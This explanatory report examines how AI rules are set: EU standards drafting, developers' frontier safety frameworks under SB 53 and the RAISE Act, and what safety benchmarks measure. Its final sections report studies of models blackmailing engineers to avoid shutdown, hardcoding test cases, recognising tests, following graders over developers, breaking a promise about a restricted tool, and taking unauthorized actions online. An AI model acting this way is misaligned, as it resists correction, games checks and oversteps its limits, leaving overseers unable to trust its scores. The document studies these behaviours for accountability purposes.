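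Suppose two companies sell hiring software, and each product wrongly rejects 12 percent of qualified women and 8 percent of qualified men. The first company decided in advance to accept a gap of up to 5 percentage points, and the second set its limit at 3. If the standard required only a documented process, both companies would have followed it, but the first could sell its product as it is, while the second would have to fix an equally biased one.

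JTC 21 is also drafting a separate standard on bias, prEN 18283. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, warned that a company could complete every step for finding and correcting bias "and then the harm may still be there". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that providers' wide discretion and industry's role in writing the standards could together weaken the limits on AI systems that act on their own.

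The Commission has grounds to demand more than a process. Its checklist for reviewing standards calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. Letting each provider set its own bias limit would be hard to reconcile with the first criterion. If the Commission applies the checklist strictly, it could refuse to reference a standard like the one in the example.

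### A definition of risk that the Commission rejected

The Commission has already rejected one text, ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that the main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published in 2023. An expert who worked on both the international and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed for the EU to use it for the Act's quality management requirement. A Microsoft employee edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the European version.

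The Commission ruled that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable because it treats risk as risk to the organization, while the Act concerns risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under that standard's definition, a company could have weighed the harm its software did to job applicants against its own lost profits. JTC 21 instead went through the international text line by line, kept what fitted the Act and changed the rest.

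An employee of a regulated firm had edited the international definition, which nearly became a regulatory shield. Adopting it would have given companies legal protection even though it left out the harms the Act was meant to prevent. It failed because a public authority had the power to refuse it and did. The expert said nobody on the international committee had challenged the definition until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

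### Expertise, speed and the missed deadlines

The best argument for having industry draft the standards is its expertise. The Commission told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into specifications takes highly technical skills, and that companies are the main users of the results. It rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. Expertise is a good reason not to ban these people, but it does not explain why the public cannot know who employs them.

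Compatibility across borders is another argument, since a company that can use the same procedures in Europe, Japan and the United States saves money. *From delay to delivery* (2025), a position paper from the European industry association Orgalim, calls for close alignment with international standards and for keeping the existing system but speeding it up.

The standards have been slow to arrive. The Commission made its first request in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first one, on quality management, in July 2026. The Commission's decision referencing it appeared on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert, almost three and a half years after the request. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, shows the standards on risk management, bias, data quality,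 human oversight and cybersecurity still in development. EN 18286 covers how a company organizes its work, so following it creates no presumption that a particular system is accurate or unbiased.

Industry is not solely to blame for the delay. Harmonised standards are standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law, and the AI Act is the first law to use them to show compliance with fundamental rights. Civil servants might have been slow at this too. But the push for compatibility caused some of the delay, because the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 held up work on quality management for more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies were stalling on purpose, though the study offers no direct evidence of this.

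In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that, according to Longterm Wiki, let a draft skip the separate formal vote if it wins the vote at the public enquiry stage. This saves time but removes a round in which consumer groups and unions could comment on the final wording.

EU lawmakers then postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply to stand-alone systems in August 2026 and to AI inside regulated products a year later. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates to July 27, 2026, moved the first deadline back 16 months to December 2, 2027, and the second back 12 months to August 2, 2028. The companies on JTC 21 therefore benefited from its slow progress, whether or not they had caused it. However, smaller companies that wanted to prepare early had to wait longer to learn what the rules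 required.

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write the missing rules itself, as "common specifications", if the standards bodies turn down its request, miss the deadline or deliver standards that do not adequately protect fundamental rights. Providers that follow these specifications gain the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning any "at this stage" and might issue guidance instead, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. This power gives JTC 21 a reason to deliver acceptable drafts even if the Commission never uses it, though the threat would be more credible if the Commission had its own text ready.

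### Court rulings on access and review

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law even though private bodies write them. The leading case, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose from a dispute in Ireland over crushed rock that had damaged a building. The Court held that it could interpret a standard once the Commission had published a reference to it, partly because the Commission must closely monitor the drafting.

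A judge hearing a discrimination case could therefore ask the Court what a standard on bias requires. The ruling did not settle whether the Court can strike down a standard's technical content. A rejected job applicant would also struggle to challenge the Commission's decision to reference a standard, because private parties can usually sue over EU measures only if the measures affect them directly. The European Parliament and member states have an easier route, because they can formally object that a referenced standard falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

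In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Commission had refused two nonprofits' request for copies of four harmonised standards. The Court held that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests. Slides from the Council of the EU explain that people can now read such standards through online portals run by the Commission and national standards bodies. Standards bodies can still sell copies, and iTeh Standards sells a PDF of EN 18286 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

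The Commission reads this ruling narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or membership lists. It also says that protecting CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests requires it to refuse requests for preparatory documents. The public therefore gains a right to read a standard only after the experts have finished debating its wording. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but commenters cannot see which company proposed a clause or what alternatives the working group rejected.

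Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy in July 2025. In a letter of April 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). Her decision of November 25 found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and suggested that it press the standards bodies to be more open. Her suggestions are not binding, so CEN and CENELEC can continue to keep the names and employers of JTC 21's members confidential.

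## Laws that hold AI developers to thresholds they set themselves

Each developer of the most powerful AI models sets its own danger thresholds in a document called a frontier safety framework. Outsiders can easily see who sets these thresholds, but they struggle to learn who drafts the EU's standards for high-risk AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar documents. California, New York and the EU have created legal duties based on these frameworks.

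A developer worried about biological weapons would write its framework in four steps:

1. Name the dangerous capability, such as helping people without expert training to make a weapon.
2. Set a threshold, the amount of help that calls for action.
3. Choose a test, such as comparing how far novices get in a laboratory with and without the model.
4. State the response, such as filtering dangerous answers, guarding the model against theft or delaying its release.

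### Three thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) each have one threshold for helping novices and a higher one for helping experts. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) has only one threshold.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Can replace scarce, world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 or worse |
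| OpenAI | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |

None of these thresholds defines how much help is too much. Suppose novices complete 10 percent of the steps in a laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, 20 percent with the best AI of 2023 and 30 percent with a new model. The new model triples their success compared with the 2021 tools and raises it by half compared with the 2023 AI. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools of 2021, while Anthropic gives the AI of 2023 as an example baseline for its higher threshold. With either baseline, the company's staff have to decide whether the improvement is "meaningful" or "significant".

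The promised responses also leave room for judgment. OpenAI says it will not release a model above its lower threshold, High, until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk. If a model reaches the higher threshold, Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the directions for preventing misuse are fine but that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Anthropic promises to maintain a set of existing protections, including filters and security controls, and to extend them to more uses at its higher threshold. But it says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

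### From voluntary promises to statutes

Anthropic hoped that frameworks like its own would become voluntary industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws" (Anthropic, 2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks with their own thresholds.

California first tried to regulate the harm more directly with SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Much of the industry opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people use them. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. They must review the framework annually and, within 30 days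 of a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

To see what SB 53 penalizes, suppose a developer promises to withhold any model that at least doubles novices' success rate at certain laboratory tasks.

- The model raises success by 80 percent, the developer releases it, and someone uses it to make a weapon. The developer has kept its promise and has not broken this part of the law, although victims could still sue for negligence.
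- The model triples success and the developer releases it anyway. The developer has violated SB 53 by departing from its framework.
- The model triples success, but the developer announces an increase of 80 percent. It has made a materially false statement, which is a separate violation unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.
- The developer changes its threshold from doubling to quadrupling, publishes the new version, explains why and releases the model. It has complied.

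New York's legislature also began with a stricter bill. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that replaced this ban with duties modeled on SB 53. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

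The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, gives officials more power. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), the Code puts into practice Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Independent experts drafted the Code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. Every signatory to its safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the provider defines its own levels of danger, decides what is acceptable and justifies the decision. It may go ahead with a model only if the model meets those criteria.

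| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds? | Developer | Developer | Provider |
| Who can reject them? | Nobody | Nobody directly, though a new state office can make rules | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Penalty for causing harm? | None | None | None for harm alone |
| Penalty for departing from the framework? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Fines if the provider has broken the AI Act |
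| Penalty for misdescribing it? | Same as above | Same as above | Fines for giving the Commission misleading information |

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign. A provider that does not sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing does not create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict its model or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By comparison, a $1 million penalty under SB 53 is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

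California covers companies' internal use of AI better than Europe does. Mehta notes that AI tools a company builds purely for its own use remain largely outside any formal regime in Europe. California's SB 53 requires frameworks to address catastrophic risks from internal use, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments. But no California official approves the thresholds, and only the attorney general can sue over a violation. Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits.

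### Two documents at one company

Developers can also choose which promises go into the document that the state enforces. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says it meets SB 53's requirements through separate compliance documents, one of which Williams and Freund identify as its Frontier Compliance Framework. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy, it would probably not violate its duty to follow the framework SB 53 requires. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply, but it would be harder to use against a company that openly changed its mind.

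A lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 shows why the choice of document matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. SB 53 had been in force since January 2026, but whether the attorney general could seek a penalty would depend partly on what Anthropic promised about contractors in its compliance framework. The public learned of the lapse because Anthropic's voluntary policy requires it to publish regular risk reports.

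### What the companies changed

All three companies rewrote parts of their frameworks in 2025 or 2026. Anthropic made its main changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and later updates to Version 3.0.

| Change | Old wording | New wording | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release only models whose risk after safeguards is "medium" or below | Release High-capability models once safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk | Clearer and more actionable criteria |
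| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excludes "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | The threats at this level do not warrant protection against them |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Significant help that makes a "mass casualty event" substantially easier | Help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Sharper definitions of critical threats |
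| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or release unless safeguards keep risks "below acceptable levels" | Stricter safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | One company cannot control the overall risk if its rivals do not act |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | "Significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Replace scarce specialists in making weapons comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Better match to the threat |

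Anthropic's May 2026 revision shows that it can be hard to tell whether a company has loosened a threshold. The threshold now covers weapons that would do less damage, which makes it stricter, but it is also looser because a model that greatly helps a team without replacing its specialists no longer crosses it. The public would need the test results to know which change had the larger effect.

The May 2025 change is easier to interpret. In the same month that Anthropic first put its stricter security standard into effect, it narrowed the list of attackers the standard required it to stop. Its reason was that misuse of biological knowledge was more likely to come from users who got around the filters than from an employee who stole the model. The argument is plausible, but an outside regulator might have asked to hear it before the change.

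Anthropic drew the most criticism for dropping its promise to pause. Its original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such promises were worthless. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in earlier versions already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals were not matching them. But they say the company failed to correct people who believed the promise was binding. Similarly, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

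Anthropic replies that its early thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before such trials ended. In doubtful cases it put the safeguards in place anyway. The ambiguity is a good reason to rewrite a threshold, but it does not explain why a company should stop promising to pause after a model has clearly crossed one. Anthropic justifies that change with the argument about rivals.

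Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that the old promise gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return.

### The threshold for automated research

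Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research changed the most. Until February 2026, one version covered any model able to do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that it was increasingly difficult to rule out a crossing with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one. However, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, without waiting to decide that the model had crossed the old threshold.

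The new threshold concerns a doubling of the pace of progress. Because AI progress multiplies from year to year, two years of progress in one means squaring the normal annual gain. Anthropic's example starts with a normal year that improves computing power threefold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

doubled pace: 9 × 9 = 81

The July 2026 version also requires the pace to be double the fastest pace Anthropic has sustained without significant help from AI. Suppose that progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI tools, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, because two years of threefold progress now take one year (3 × 3 = 9), but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic requires this because it wants to detect AI improving itself at an accelerating rate, which steady progress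 may not lead to.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic reported in August that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the example above, that would mean a 76-fold improvement instead of 81-fold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

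Anthropic told investors in a November 10 stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The public cannot check those forecasts. Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and, if it heavily redacts a risk report, an outside review. METR already has some influence over these reports. In May, METR (2026) published an original review of part of the February report and an updated review that anticipated changes to the public version.

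Anthropic then went further than this part of its policy required. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that at the end of November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. OpenAI has also applied its framework to its own disadvantage. In 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks, after rating earlier models only High. Companies therefore do not always redefine a threshold to avoid crossing it. But SB 53 did not require Anthropic to pause, and Anthropic can decide when to resume.

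### Evidence that developers shaped the rules

For a 2024 paper on regulatory capture, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favored some goals over others. Fifteen of them described agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned the capture of academic research. The interviews predate SB 53 and record what the experts believed, so they cannot show that companies were responsible for a particular clause.

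In "Anti-Regulatory AI" (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue more specifically that companies can use safety evaluations and alignment techniques, which aim to make models behave as intended, to steer regulators toward voluntary standards that industry controls. They support this by analyzing the technologies, how companies present them, and how the technologies interact with the law. Their analysis shows how safety work could serve this purpose, but not what legislators would have done without that work. An evaluation that helps a company resist regulation can also detect a real danger.

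The frameworks' history supports part of their argument. Companies invented the documents, and legislators in California and New York ended up with laws based on them after governors rejected stricter bills. Anthropic says that encouraging governments to require such frameworks was "exactly what our RSP had set out to do". The label "anti-regulatory" fits the company less well, since it supported SB 53. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by its chief executive, proposes laws that would add audits, outside evaluators working inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. However, a law that mostly requires what a company already does costs that company little and imposes new costs on rivals that do less.

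Governments have also kept some control by naming the risks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework in April 2025, but three months later the EU's Code listed harmful manipulation as a risk that signatories must assess. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its voluntary policy when it rewrote the policy in February, but SB 53 and the Code both cover them.

### One shared definition or many private ones

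In insurance, the actuarial profession supplied a single definition of fair pricing that regulators could apply to every company. A court that accepted this definition, as a Florida court did in 1983, protected the whole industry. Frontier AI developers have no shared definition of safety. A model could cross OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons but not Anthropic's, and neither company could cite its own wording as the legal meaning of "safe". This may change if the companies' frameworks converge, because SB 53 requires developers to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices", and a court in a negligence case might treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care.

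California's attorney general can also enforce a developer's published framework against it, much as consumer advocates used the actuaries' principles against insurers that charged loyal customers more. But when the actuaries' society withdrew its principles, regulators pressed it into restoring them, whereas a developer that weakens its framework under SB 53 only has to publish and justify the change.

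Insurers also faced some review of their prices, and Pennsylvania's commissioner could reject even rates that matched costs. Because California's officials cannot reject a developer's threshold, the developer reduces its legal risk by promising less. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staffing or spending on its safety goals. An attorney general could easily check such a promise, so a company's lawyers have a reason to leave it out of the document the state enforces.

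## What safety and alignment scores measure

Danger thresholds concern what a model can do, but developers also publish scores for how their models tend to behave, such as how often they lie, discriminate or help with a crime. Suppose a developer tells a certifier that its model behaved well in all 1,000 scenarios of a published safety test. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations the model will meet, the certifier could be 95 percent confident that the model misbehaves in less than about 0.3 percent of them. A model that handles a million requests a day could still misbehave up to about 3,000 times a day. But nobody can draw a random sample of future use, so the certifier also has to ask how the scenarios relate to safety in practice.

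Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. A test can lose validity once people start aiming for a good score. This is known as Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose a developer trains a coding model by rewarding programs that give the right output for ten test inputs. The model may learn to write programs that just list those ten outputs, which get a perfect score but fail on an eleventh input. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely "hardcode" test cases like this.

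### Safety scores that track general capability

A safety score can also rise because a model has become better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on a common scale. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models:

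capability score = w₁ × score on benchmark 1 + … + w₁₂ × score on benchmark 12

This single number captured about 71 percent of the variation in the 12 scores. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the models are in the same order, and −100 percent means the order is reversed. They counted correlations below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 percent.

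| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical conduct in text-based games | −50% |
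| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with capability. A developer could improve its score on one of these by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so a model that picks a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Others include the answer and serve only as a comparison. Scores on the questions that include the answer had a 77 percent correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety metric.

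The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right a share a of the time, the score is:

Brier score = (a − c)² + a × (1 − a)

The first part of the Brier score is the calibration error, and the second depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 90 percent of the time but reports 80 percent confidence scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, which is worse. Among the language models in the study, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while the calibration error had a 20 percent correlation.

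A safety score can still be useful when the correlation is high. If larger models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit, and a certifier assessing the product may not care why. But the correlation undermines the claim that the developer's safety work produced the improvement. A low correlation proves little, since random scores would also produce one. The negative correlations are more worrying for a certifier who relies on an overall safety average, because gains on TruthfulQA could hide growing knowledge of biological weapons.

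In 2025, some of the same researchers built a test called MASK that separates honesty from accuracy. It first records what a model says is true without pressure, then pressures the model to say otherwise. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which supports the 2024 finding that truthfulness benchmarks mostly measured accuracy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) showed that developers can also improve safety scores separately from capability. In that study, AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, and the best methods reduced the failures while largely preserving general capability. The exact correlations from 2024 may no longer hold, since developers now train models differently, and Ren and colleagues recommended rechecking them regularly.

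### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic tested its Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to stop this behavior in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

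| Training text | Tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the AI's answers | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two methods both produced scores of about 1 percent, so a certifier who saw only those scores could not have told the models apart. But the model trained on advice did best overall on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training on lookalike dilemmas had lowered the test result without reducing misbehavior on audits the training had not targeted. They called the method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to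 remove it.

Training on reasons generalized better. The advice came from a process in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, and without that step the misbehavior rate rose to 19 percent. In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and on stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

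Anthropic trained some models, including the commercially released Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas similar to those in the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's misalignment rate on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0 percent, and that researchers then altered its internal activity to make it less aware of being tested. A score of zero could mean that the model was safer, that it had been trained on similar cases, or that it recognized the test.

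A model's written reasoning does not always show whether it is treating a situation as a test. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues translated the model's internal activity into text (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). In some cases, that activity indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test, although it had not written this.

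If a certifier publishes a fixed test, any developer can generate thousands of similar cases to train on. A company that wants to stop blackmail would start with examples of blackmail, as Anthropic did, so this need not be cheating. The test can also remain informative after such training. Chen and colleagues' agents deliberately trained models to do well on public benchmarks, and the improvements carried over to a held-back benchmark, to multi-turn audits and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Whether a gain is real depends on the training method, so a certifier would need to know what the developer trained on, or run a second test the developer has not seen.

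### Models that act on what the grader rewards

Keeping the questions secret would not help if a model can work out what the grader rewards. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. A grader, often another program, scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers intended or simply what the grader rewards. These look the same when the grader rewards the intended behavior.

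Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents indicated that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the Python language, while OpenAI's leaders prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The difference in behavior is the grader gap:

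grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the developer prefers them

If the first copy used comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favor. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both parties and negative for one that followed the developer.

The gap tended to grow from early to late training. When the researchers set users against developers, without a grader, the gap stayed small. They then repeated the experiment with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether its training documents said graders reward honesty or finishing the task. The early version was much less sensitive to this.

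To check the method, the researchers applied it to another model before and after Redwood Research trained that model to exploit its graders. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points, as expected if the method works. The o3 results come from unfinished versions of an older model, so they do not measure how strongly any released model follows graders. But they show that a model can score high on honesty even if it would lie when it expected a different grader. Publishing the scoring rules could make this worse. Documents about what graders reward changed the models' behavior in the experiment, and a certifier's public rulebook might do the same if it ended up in training data.

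The third piece of evidence is a general judgment by Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI similarly called generalization the "fundamental challenge" of alignment in a post quoted by Reece (2026) in *Alignment and distrust*. If they are right, a fixed test supports claims only about situations much like those in the test.

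Recent incidents fit this view. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail or the other misconduct in the fictional dilemmas. Yet Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had switched off its cyber safeguards, so the incident does not show how the model behaves in normal use. Anthropic still attributed this and three earlier incidents partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

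Most of the 2026 evidence comes from the developers or from researchers working with them. Outsiders could not have run the o3 experiment without OpenAI's unfinished models, and Anthropic was best placed to know which of its models had been trained on dilemmas similar to those in the test. Both companies published results that make their scores look less reliable, which is a reason to believe those results. But they also decide which experiments to run and which to publish. *Teaching Claude Why* presents a failure together with the company's remedy, and Anthropic also ran the separate audit that favored the remedy. A certifier should probably give more weight to a developer's admission that a test missed something than to its report that a new method worked. Anthropic was planning to have METR review the 2026 incidents independently.

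### Scoring a model against its maker's specification

A test of alignment also needs a standard of good behavior, and companies often supply their own. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and conduct the company intends for Claude, and OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. If a company specifies that its chatbot should not volunteer opinions on abortion, and the chatbot complies in 98 of 100 test conversations, the certifier learns that the product mostly does what the company promised. This is useful because customers and regulators can hold a company only to aims it has published.

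A score for how closely a model follows its specification cannot show whether the aim is right or the specification omits something important. Los Angeles had the same difficulty in *Manhart*, where it could prove that women's pensions cost more but not that women should pay more. A company could also raise its score by rewriting the specification to match what the model already does.

Even consistency can be hard to establish. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, so a certifier's result could depend on the wording of the question. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models. The company says some of its specialized models do not fully fit the document, and a good score for the main product would be little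 evidence about those models.

### Two measures of political even-handedness

In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a way to measure political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. OpenAI's GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively and refusing without good reason. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate its Model Spec and used them to develop and check the grading.

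Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to paired prompts, such as requests to defend Democratic and Republican health policies. It uses 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two answers are similarly detailed, helpful and well supported. It also records whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refused to help.

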